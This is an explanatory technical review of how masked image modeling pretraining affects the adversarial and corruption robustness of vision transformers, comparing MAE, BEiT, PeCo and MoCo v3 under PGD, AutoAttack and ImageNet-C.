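# Masked image modeling pretraining and the adversarial robustness of vision transformers

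## How masked pretraining and adversarial training work

Masked image modeling (MIM) trains a neural network on unlabeled images. The network receives each image with part of it hidden and learns to predict the hidden part from what is visible. This first stage, called pretraining, gives the network general visual features. The second stage, fine-tuning, adapts the network to a task such as classification by training it further on labeled images. The idea for MIM came from language models such as BERT, which learn by filling in missing words. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) still describes MIM as a popular choice for large-scale vision pretraining.

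An attacker can alter an image so slightly that a person notices nothing, but an image classifier will often assign it to the wrong class. Adversarial robustness is the ability to classify images correctly despite such attacks. Researchers disagree about whether masked image modeling (MIM) improves robustness, reduces it, or makes no difference, partly because they use the same name for different measurements.

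### From image to patches

MIM usually trains a vision transformer (ViT). Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted this architecture from language processing in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A ViT cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a language model treats words. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, an image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches.

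Each patch contains 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colors). A learned linear map turns them into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. An extra token, the class token, joins the sequence to collect information about the whole image. The sequence then passes through a stack of identical blocks. In each block, self-attention updates every token using information from the others, and a small feed-forward network processes the tokens one at a time. ViT-S is smaller than ViT-B, which has 12 blocks and 86 million parameters. ViT-L has 24 blocks and 307 million parameters, and ViT-H has 32 and 632 million.

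Convolutional networks have locality built into every layer. A ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, so it needs a lot of data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labeled images in 1,000 classes, ViT-L did worse than the smaller ViT-B. The full benefit of model size appeared only with some 300 million labeled images. MIM is attractive because it extracts more from the images without requiring more labels.

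### One image through a masked autoencoder

The best-known form of MIM is the masked autoencoder (MAE), which He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. MAE removes a random 75% of an image's patches, leaving 49 if the image has 196. The encoder, an ordinary ViT, processes only the remaining patches and returns one vector for each.

A second, lighter network, the decoder, then receives a full sequence of 196 vectors. The 49 encoded patches are in their original positions, and each of the 147 gaps holds a copy of one learned vector, the mask token. Position vectors distinguish the gaps from one another. The decoder has 8 blocks and needs about 9% as much computation per token as a ViT-L encoder. For every patch, it outputs 768 numbers that predict the pixels. The loss is the mean squared error between the predicted and true pixels, computed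 only on the 147 hidden patches. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce this error. Afterwards, the decoder is discarded, and fine-tuning starts from the encoder, which now receives all 196 patches.

The high masking ratio matters because images are redundant. A network can fill a single missing patch by extending the lines and colors around it, without recognizing what the picture shows. In experiments by He and colleagues, ratios from 40% to 80% worked well after fine-tuning. BERT, by comparison, typically hides 15% of its words. Keeping mask tokens out of the encoder cut training time by a factor of 2.8 for ViT-L and avoided training the encoder on a kind of input that is absent after pretraining. The pretrained ViT-L reached 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 82.5% for one trained from scratch with a carefully tuned recipe.

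Masked pretraining trains the encoder to handle missing patches, but the patches it receives are clean, and the loss contains no term for small changes spread over the whole image. The procedure involves no attacker, so any effect on adversarial robustness would have to be a by-product.

### What the network predicts

Other forms of MIM keep the outline and change the details. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, write the common objective in a form close to this:

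$$\min_{E,\,h}\; L\big(h(E(x_u, p),\, p),\; y_m\big)$$

Here $x_u$ stands for the visible patches, $p$ for the positions of visible and hidden patches, $E$ for the encoder and $h$ for the prediction head (in MAE, the decoder). The target $y_m$ is what the network predicts about the hidden patches, and $L$ measures the error. Training averages this loss over many images and random masks. The methods differ most in their choice of $y_m$.

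MAE predicts raw pixels or, in a variant, pixels normalized by the mean and standard deviation of their own patch. *SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also predicts pixels, but it replaces the decoder with a single linear layer. Its encoder receives the whole grid, with mask tokens in the hidden places. The loss is the average absolute error on the hidden pixels. By default, SimMIM hides 60% of the image, in regions of 32 by 32 pixels so that the middle of each region is some distance from anything visible.

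BEiT replaces pixels with a vocabulary. Before pretraining starts, a separate network called a tokenizer learns to compress an image into a grid of 14 by 14 whole-number codes, each drawn from a list of 8,192, from which its partner network can rebuild the picture. BEiT then hides about 40% of the patches, in contiguous blocks, and the network must name the code at each hidden place. Formally it maximizes

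$$\sum_{i \in M} \log p(z_i \mid x^{M}),$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x^{M}$ the masked image and $z_i$ the correct code at position $i$. In defense of this detour, Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, argue that pixel prediction wastes a network's capacity on fine detail and on relations between close neighbors, while a code summarizes a patch at a higher level.

The quality of the codes depends on BEiT's tokenizer, which was trained with a pixel-by-pixel loss. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2021) argue in *PeCo* that such a loss disagrees with human judgment, because blurring an image changes its appearance a lot but produces little pixel error, whereas shifting it slightly does the reverse. PeCo therefore also trains its tokenizer with a perceptual loss, which compares the original and rebuilt images by their features inside another pretrained ViT. The pretraining step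 then follows BEiT.

MaskFeat needs no tokenizer because its target is the histogram of oriented gradients, a descriptor from older computer vision. A simple filter finds the direction and strength of the brightness change at each pixel, and a histogram counts the directions within each small cell, giving more weight to stronger changes. Scaling the histogram to unit length removes most of the effect of lighting and contrast, leaving a description of edges and local shape.

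| Method | Share hidden | Encoder receives | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 75% | visible patches only | pixels | squared error |
| SimMIM | 60% | visible patches and mask tokens | pixels | absolute error |
| BEiT | about 40%, in blocks | visible patches and mask tokens | discrete codes | cross-entropy |
| PeCo | as BEiT | visible patches and mask tokens | discrete codes from a perceptual tokenizer | cross-entropy |
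| MaskFeat | 40% in its video experiments | visible patches and mask tokens | gradient histograms | squared error |

(Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer.)

The choice of target makes a modest difference to accuracy on ordinary images. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2021) introduced MaskFeat in *Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*. With a fixed recipe for a ViT-B, they obtained 82.5% on ImageNet with pixels, 82.8% with codes like BEiT's and 83.6% with gradient histograms, against 81.8% without MIM. He and colleagues, working with ViT-L, found almost no difference between normalized pixels and codes, at 85.4% and 85.3%. Bao and colleagues' case against pixels is therefore not well supported for clean accuracy. It may be stronger for robustness, since Huang and colleagues suspect that pixel targets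 reduce it.

These methods differ in several ways at once, which complicates comparisons of their performance under attack. BEiT differs from MAE in its target, masking ratio, mask shape and encoder input. Its tokenizer, taken from the image generator DALL-E, was trained on 250 million outside images. PeCo's tokenizer takes its perceptual loss from a contrastively pretrained network, so some of what that network learned can reach PeCo through the tokenizer's codes.

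MIM is usually compared with supervised and contrastive pretraining. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict each image's labeled class and can ignore anything that doesn't help it do so. Contrastive pretraining needs no class labels. MoCo v3, introduced in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Chen, Xie and He, 2021), takes two random crops of an image, alters each at random, and encodes them with two networks, one of which is a slowly moving average of the other. The loss falls when the two encodings resemble each other more than they resemble those of other images in the batch. CLIP uses the same kind of loss to match images with their captions. Contrastive pretraining thus teaches the network to disregard whatever the alterations change, while MIM trains it to keep enough detail to reconstruct what is missing. Contrastive methods depend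 heavily on strong alterations of color and framing, whereas MAE needs only random cropping and loses only about one point of accuracy without it. These alterations could themselves affect robustness, so a difference in robustness between MoCo v3 and MAE can't be attributed to masking alone.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Let $x$ be an image that a classifier correctly assigns to class $y$. An adversarial example is another image $x + \delta$ that the classifier assigns to some other class, where the perturbation $\delta$ stays within a fixed limit:

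$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon.$$

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. When color values are scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 4/255 means that each value can change by at most four of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. All the values can change at once, and a 224 by 224 image has 150,528 of them.

Random noise of this size rarely does much damage. An attacker who knows the network's weights can do far better by following the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each color value. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both attack and defense. It repeats one update:

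$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for its classification loss. Each step moves every color value by a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls back any value that has left the budget. PGD often starts from a random point within the budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single large step.

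Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. This count is an upper bound, because a better attack might have caused more errors. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how loose the bound can be with PGD. PGD's fixed step size is often a poor choice. Also, when a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. When Croce and Hein divided one such classifier's output scores by a constant, PGD found many more adversarial examples, even though the division changes none of the classifier's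 decisions. This condition, in which an attack fails even though adversarial examples exist, is called gradient masking.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to get misclassified. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The last, Square Attack, only queries the classifier and uses no gradients, which makes it useful against gradient masking. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published classifiers, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the original papers had reported. They present it as a minimal test for every new defense. A robustness gain that appears only under PGD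 is therefore less trustworthy than one that also appears under AutoAttack.

### Why 4/255

Experiments on ImageNet usually set ε to 4/255, half the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed both values in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They took the values from earlier work, which aimed to keep ε small enough that no allowed perturbation would change an image's true class.

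That idea limits how large ε can be, but it does not explain why 4/255 in particular is used. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) applies the same reasoning to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and Singh, Croce and Hein trained some ImageNet models at 8/255 in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023). The smaller value is probably used because robustness is harder to achieve on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues note that higher resolution makes attacks stronger at a fixed ε, and an ImageNet input has 49 times as many color values as a CIFAR-10 image. Even at 4/255, their best large model was only 56.3% accurate under AutoAttack. The value is best understood as a convention, small enough that test results can still distinguish good defenses from bad ones.

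Even a budget of 4/255 is too large to reveal differences between classifiers that were never trained against attacks. Huang and colleagues compare such models at 0.5/255 and 1/255. Robust accuracy at one of these budgets is almost no help in predicting robust accuracy in the other setting.

### Training against attacks

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts:

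$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, which a few steps of PGD approximate in practice. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Training alternates between the two, computing new perturbations after each weight update.

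Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training step. With two attack steps per image, training takes roughly three times as much computation as usual, and with ten steps roughly eleven times. Singh and colleagues used two steps and trained for 50 to 300 epochs (passes through the dataset), so their longest runs were equivalent to about 900 ordinary epochs. Even on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) used a one-step attack to save computation.

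Adversarial training is especially difficult for ViTs because they have few built-in assumptions about images and must learn the basics of vision while an attacker distorts every example. Singh and colleagues call adversarial training on ImageNet a non-trivial optimization problem in which runs can fail completely, and earlier groups had seen ViTs collapse when adversarial training was combined with the strong data augmentation that ViTs normally rely on. Starting from a network that already classifies clean images well eases the problem. A ViT-S that began adversarial training from random weights reached 31.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. When it started instead from weights produced by ordinary supervised training on the same dataset, the same 50 epochs of adversarial training brought it to 39.1%, and its clean accuracy rose from 61.5% to 66.8%. The same change raised the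 robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network of similar size, by 4.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the ViT-S.

### Three questions under one name

A claim that MIM "improves robustness" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

Calling a masked image modeling (MIM) model robust may mean that it is robust after ordinary fine-tuning. To test this, researchers pretrain a network, fine-tune it on clean labeled images and attack the result. Huang and colleagues do this because the robustness of a pretrained network is hard to assess on its own. The test measures the combined effect of pretraining and fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can erase differences between pretrained networks or create differences that have little to do with pretraining.

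It may also mean that a MIM model is a good initialization for adversarial training. The adversarial stage then supplies the robustness, and the pretrained weights are good if they help that stage reach a better result or finish sooner. The weights don't need to be robust themselves. The clean ViT-S that Singh and colleagues started from was, by their own account, plainly not robust, yet it still added 7.3 points. A poor score for MAE after ordinary fine-tuning is therefore no reason to reject it as a starting point. But that gain came from supervised weights, so showing that MAE weights would do as well or better requires comparing the two under the same adversarial recipe and budget.

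The remaining sense concerns whether modifying the pretraining task, for instance by perturbing the visible patches while the network learns to reconstruct the clean image, adds robustness that plain MIM lacks. *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks* (Qi and Shah, 2022), a review of such methods, notes that adversarial pretraining has no labels, so it must attack the pretraining loss instead of the classification loss, which is the one that ultimately matters and the one adversarial training attacks. A perturbation that spoils a reconstruction need not change the predicted class. Many of these methods are also not designed for robustness; they use adversaries to make the pretraining task harder, hoping to improve accuracy on clean images. Crediting the modified task with a gain in robustness requires comparing the model with one that had the same pretraining without the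 perturbations and the same fine-tuning.

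## Attacks on models fine-tuned without adversarial training

Huang and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison of models fine-tuned without adversarial training. They tested five ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture, a ViT-B with 16×16-pixel patches. Three were pretrained with MIM (BEiT, PeCo or MAE) for 800 epochs, one was pretrained contrastively with MoCo v3, and the baseline was trained with supervision. Fine-tuning lasted 100 epochs.

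### Five classifiers under very small perturbations

Besides PGD and AutoAttack, Huang and colleagues used three other attacks. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random starting point. A momentum variant accumulates gradients from earlier steps to keep its direction steadier. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a small change that alters the model's decision, rather than maximizing the loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change. PGD, the basic iterative method and the momentum variant ran for 20 steps.

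| Pretraining | Clean | PGD, 0.5/255 | AutoAttack, 0.5/255 | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.1 | 32.1 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 25.2 |
| BEiT | 83.2 | 25.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| PeCo | 84.5 | 31.2 | 3.9 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 24.0 |
| MAE | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 5.9 |

(Accuracy on ImageNet, in percent.)

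MAE has the lowest accuracy in every attack test except one, where it and BEiT both score zero. It is more accurate than the supervised network on clean images, but 11.9 points less accurate under PGD with a perturbation of half a color step. That gap is much too large to be explained by the choice of test images. Results with the basic iterative method were within 0.3 points of those with PGD, and the five classifiers ranked in the same order under the momentum attack.

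Huang and colleagues conclude that MAE is less robust than supervised pretraining, while BEiT and PeCo are about as robust. The claim about MAE is well supported for these five networks, but the claim about BEiT and PeCo depends on the attack. PeCo scores 5 points above the supervised network under PGD at 0.5/255, but 2.2 points below it under AutoAttack. PeCo's AutoAttack score is an eighth of its PGD score, compared with almost a quarter for the supervised network, so PGD seems to have missed proportionally more adversarial examples for PeCo. Under AutoAttack, the more reliable test, all three MIM models score below the supervised one. MoCo v3 doesn't lead in every test, since PeCo scores higher under PGD at 1/255.

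The order shifts again under ℓ2 budgets, which limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the largest change to any one color value. When Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with these budgets, MAE was again last in all eight tests, but in one it nearly matched the supervised network, keeping 58.4% against 58.7% under PGD at the smaller budget. Under AutoAttack, MAE kept 5.9% and the supervised network 13.7%, and this time BEiT (19.2%) and PeCo (15.9%) both beat the supervised network. Oddly, at the larger budget the supervised network kept 20.8% under the basic iterative method but only 0.2% under PGD, although the two attacks are nearly identical. Their settings probably differed in some way that the paper does not explain.

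MAE ranks last across attacks, while the order of the other four methods changes. Huang and colleagues attribute MAE's weakness to its pixel targets, which they think make it depend on fine detail. The attack results alone can't establish this, because the methods differ in more than their targets.

### Robustness curves in ARES-Bench

Testing at only one or two perturbation budgets can be misleading. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that an earlier dispute over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks arose because the two sides tested at different budgets. Their benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet models and plots accuracy against budget. A binary search finds the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image, and the curve shows the share of images still classified correctly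 at each budget. Because this takes so much computation, they used 1,000 random validation images, which leaves an uncertainty of up to about three percentage points either way.

In ARES-Bench, MAE made ViTs less robust to AutoAttack than ordinary supervised training did, especially at larger budgets, whereas MoCo v3 made a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, more robust. This is weaker independent confirmation of Huang and colleagues than it appears, because the two methods were tested on different architectures. The MAE models, a ViT-B and a ViT-L, and the MoCo v3 model each have a baseline of their own architecture, so the curves show how each method affected its own network but not how the two would compare in the same one.

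Architecture can reverse the effect of pretraining. In the same benchmark, supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with 14 million images, made ViTs more robust but made Swin, another kind of vision transformer, less robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) found that which architecture was more robust depended on the pretraining method. MoCo v3 was less robust as a ViT than as a ResNet-50, while the reverse was true of DINO, a method that trains one network to match another's output on different views of an image. The study doesn't show where MAE ranks, because none of its seven self-supervised methods is a form of MIM, but it does support ARES-Bench's result for MoCo v3. With frozen ResNet-50 encoders, MoCo v3's accuracy fell from 74.6% to an average of 40.5% over a range of attacks, while the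 supervised network's fell from 76.1% to 34.5%.

The ViT baseline in ARES-Bench is also a problem. The supervised ViT-B has a clean accuracy of only 75.8%, six points less than the supervised ViT-B of Huang and colleagues and almost eight less than the MAE model beside it. Liu and colleagues observe that several of their more accurate supervised networks lose accuracy faster as the perturbation budget grows, and that the plain ViT withstands large perturbations best of all. MAE is therefore being compared with an unusually inaccurate and unusually resistant baseline. The curves don't rule out that a modern supervised recipe that brought the ViT up to MAE's clean accuracy would make its accuracy fall just as steeply under attack.

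An appendix to the paper states that MAE improves the robustness of ViTs, which contradicts the main text. This is probably a slip, because the same sentence contrasts MAE with MoCo v3, which it describes as beneficial.

### Robust accuracy at the usual budget

AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 1/255 reduced the accuracy of all five of Huang and colleagues' classifiers to 0.4% or less. Their robust accuracy can't be higher at the usual budget of 4/255, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

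You, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Pretrained Features*, tested MIM models at that budget. They pretrained ViT-B networks with MAE and SimMIM for 800 epochs, then fine-tuned them on clean images for 100 epochs. The MAE model's accuracy fell from 83.05% on clean images to 0.25% under ten-step PGD, and the SimMIM model's fell from 83.62% to 1.13%. AutoAttack, run on 5,000 images, reduced both models' accuracy to 0.00%.

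Under the single-step fast gradient sign method, the MAE model kept 28.29% accuracy and SimMIM 30.38%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, MAE kept only 1.9% under PGD, even though the budget was a quarter of the size. A single large step follows the gradient at the original image, but the gradient may change direction long before the step ends. Results from this attack alone would therefore suggest that masked pretraining had produced a moderately robust classifier.

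Accuracy under attack also depends on the dataset. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned MAE on DTD, which contains 47 kinds of texture, and on CUB200, a set of bird photographs. PGD at 4/255 reduced accuracy from 72.4% to 39.4% on the textures and from 81.8% to 17.8% on the birds. These scores under attack are much higher than on ImageNet, probably in part because there are fewer classes to confuse. AutoAttack reduced them to 5.2% and 0.2%. The test included no supervised or contrastive network, so it doesn't add to the ranking, but it shows that a model with a respectable PGD score at the full budget can still misclassify almost every image under AutoAttack.

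With adversarial training, a ViT-B reaches 49.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. Without it or another source of robustness, the choice of pretraining method makes no visible difference at that budget. Differences between methods appear only at budgets of about 1/255 or less, or under attacks too weak to find most adversarial examples. Choosing BEiT over MAE and then fine-tuning normally therefore gives a classifier no protection against a capable attacker.

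### What the ranking can still tell

A ranking at tiny budgets does reflect how close each network's decision boundaries are to the images. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that the classifier gets right and that lie further than ε from its nearest decision boundary. By the PGD figures, about 68% of the images that the supervised network classifies correctly lie within 0.5/255 of a boundary, compared with about 83% for MAE. (AutoAttack would put both figures above 90%.) MAE's boundaries therefore tend to be closer to the data, and it's reasonable to ask what in its training causes this.

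Robustness to perturbations of half a color step is more a scientific question than a security one, because such a perturbation is smaller than any change an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. To apply one exactly, an attacker would have to alter the network's numerical input, and an attacker with that access could usually apply a larger perturbation.

The ranking reflects fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Fine-tuning recipes for pretrained ViTs usually give lower blocks smaller learning rates, multiplying the rate by a fixed factor at each step down the network. In a 12-block ViT, a factor of 0.65 gives the bottom block about 0.6% of the top learning rate, while 0.75 gives it about 3%. Huang and colleagues note that MAE often uses a larger factor than BEiT and PeCo, so its pretrained blocks learn faster and can move further from their starting weights.

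Huang and colleagues compared the features of clean and attacked images block by block. Attacks disturbed MAE, BEiT and PeCo to a similar degree until the last three blocks, where MAE's features deviated much more. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changes these blocks more in MAE, because knowledge about pixels is further from what classification requires. If they are right, some of MAE's fragility arises during fine-tuning, and a gentler recipe might remove part of it. One could test this by fine-tuning each pretrained network with several learning-rate factors and random seeds, then attacking them all with AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues report only one result per method.

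Recipes can also affect the scores by changing the classifier's confidence. Many recipes blend training images or soften the labels, which makes the classifier less confident and so less prone to gradient masking. Two recipes could therefore produce different PGD scores even if the networks' decision boundaries are equally close to the images.

The strong image alterations (augmentation) in contrastive pretraining complicate the comparison with MoCo v3. Huang and colleagues think they explain why MoCo v3 is more robust. Çağatan and colleagues think the main cause is the projection head, a small extra network that processes the encoder's output during pretraining. They tested three generations of MoCo and found that attacks removed 71% of the accuracy of the first, 52% of the second and 46% of the third. The second version introduced both the projection head and stronger augmentation. But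 they used published weights that differ in several respects at once, and they acknowledge that they had no properly controlled comparison of augmentations, so neither explanation is secure.

### Frozen encoders

Researchers can remove fine-tuning from the comparison by freezing the pretrained encoder and training only a simple classifier on its output. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) did this with 18 encoders, including several sizes of MAE, in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. Some of their attacks targeted the classifier, as is usual, while others targeted the encoder's features without using the classifier.

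The feature attack needs no labels. It first averages the encoder's feature vectors over many training images and subtracts this mean $\mu$ from every vector. For an image $x$ and an encoder $f$, it then searches for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\cos\big(f(x') - \mu,\; f(x) - \mu\big),$$

the cosine similarity between the new features and the original ones. The search takes 50 steps of PGD. No color value may change by more than 8/255, and the typical (root-mean-square) change is about 2.5/255. Pulfer and colleagues saved the results as ordinary image files and loaded them again before testing, so their perturbations survive rounding to whole color steps.

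They measured accuracy on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Their detailed results include three other encoders besides MAE. DINOv2 combines DINO's training objective with a masked one and trains on a much larger dataset. MSN trains a network to represent a partly masked view of an image the same way a second network represents another view of it. The last column below shows the results when they computed the feature attack on a different encoder, iBOT, and gave the resulting images to these encoders. The typical change to an image was larger in that test, about 6.4/255.

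| Frozen ViT-B encoder | Clean | Feature attack | Classifier attack | Feature attack computed on iBOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 85.0 | 5.4 | – | – |
| DINOv2 | 90.5 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 85.5 |
| MSN | 85.8 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 75.1 |
| MAE | 71.5 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 49.5 |

(Accuracy on Imagenette, in percent.)

MAE no longer ranks last when frozen encoders are attacked directly. DINOv2 is the most fragile under the feature attack, DINO is also less robust than MAE, and MAE is slightly ahead under the classifier attack. However, these results are not evidence that MAE is robust.

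All of these scores are so close to zero that a difference of a few points is weak evidence of which encoder has the wider margins. MAE also starts from a much lower clean accuracy, since a simple classifier can make less use of its features. A fair test of Huang and colleagues' ranking would use attacks of 0.5/255 or 1/255 on the frozen encoders, which are weak enough for differences in robustness to be measurable.

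When the adversarial images are computed on iBOT, the order reverses. MAE loses 22 points, MSN about 11 and DINOv2 only 5. This is consistent with MAE being the fragile one, but the effect of a transferred attack depends on how the source and target networks are related as well as on how sensitive the target is. Pulfer and colleagues found no clear pattern to which pairs of encoders shared adversarial examples.

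Their experiments also show that full fine-tuning changes a network enough that attacks on the pretrained encoder mostly fail. They computed feature attacks on the original MAE encoder and applied them to a version fully fine-tuned on ImageNet, which classified 87.3% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 6.2% for the frozen encoder. With LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, accuracy was 15.6%. The fully fine-tuned network's weaknesses are therefore not simply those of the encoder it came from, though You and colleagues' direct attacks show that such networks still aren't robust.

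I-JEPA, a newer encoder, could help test the suspicion that predicting pixels makes MAE fragile. It hides parts of an image as MAE does but predicts their representations instead of their pixels, so if the suspicion is right, it should do better under the same small perturbations. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) attacked I-JEPA and three related encoders on chest X-rays, keeping the encoders frozen. I-JEPA fared worst, with its AUROC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) falling by as much as 0.12. The attack that caused this drop starts from a large random change and gradually shrinks it while the prediction stays wrong. It had only 80 queries per image, far fewer than it normally needs, so the remaining changes may have been large. The study has no MAE model for comparison, and neither it nor Pulfer and colleagues' set of 18 includes DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

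## Tests with blur, noise, missing patches and unusual images

An attacker looks for the change to an image that most increases a particular classifier's error. Fog and camera shake also cause errors, but they aren't tailored to the network. Papers on masked pretraining often report both kinds of test as "robustness", although MAE does much better with fog and blur than under attack.

### Average case and worst case

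The standard test of everyday image damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from ImageNet's validation images. It has 15 types of corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital artifacts such as JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Accuracy on ImageNet-C estimates an average,

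$$\Pr_{(x,y),\,c}\big[f(c(x)) = y\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $c$ a corruption from the fixed list. Robust accuracy is much stricter:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big].$$

Average accuracy over a set of corruptions can stay high even when some of them cause errors, while worst-case accuracy counts an image as an error if any one perturbation causes the model to misclassify it.

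A rough calculation shows how much more an attack can raise the loss than random noise of the same size. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to color value $i$. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$. An attacker who can change each value by up to $\epsilon$ gives every $\delta_i$ the sign of $g_i$ and raises the loss by about $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. If each value instead changes by $\epsilon$ with a random sign, most of the terms cancel, and the typical change is only about $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. When all the gradients are of equal size, the attacker's change is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of color values. For a 224 by 224 image, that factor is about 388. The true factor differs because gradients are uneven and networks aren't linear, but a classifier can still withstand noise and fail under an attack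 of the same size. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defense that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations.

The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE), for which lower is better. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines it in two steps:

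$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. An mCE of 50% therefore means that the network makes roughly half as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassifies half the images.

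Relative mean corruption error (relative mCE) first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only the error that corruption adds. By that measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNets. Plain mCE reflects both resistance to corruption and accuracy on clean images, and this overlap matters a great deal for MAE.

### The baseline changes the verdict

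Kaiming He and colleagues tested their fine-tuned MAE models on ImageNet-C and three sets of unusual images, without further training. ImageNet-A contains photographs that are hard to classify, ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. Their supervised baselines used the same architectures and a strong training recipe.

| Test | ViT-B, MAE | ViT-B, supervised | ViT-L, MAE | ViT-L, supervised | ViT-H, MAE | ViT-H, supervised |
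|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.6 | 82.3 | 85.9 | 82.6 | 86.9 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | 51.7 | 45.8 | 41.8 | 42.3 | 33.8 | 41.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 35.9 | 27.2 | 57.1 | 29.6 | 68.2 | 33.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 48.3 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 50.9 | 64.4 | 50.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 34.5 | 35.6 | 45.3 | 37.5 | 49.6 | 38.0 |

(All figures in percent; accuracy except for ImageNet-C.)

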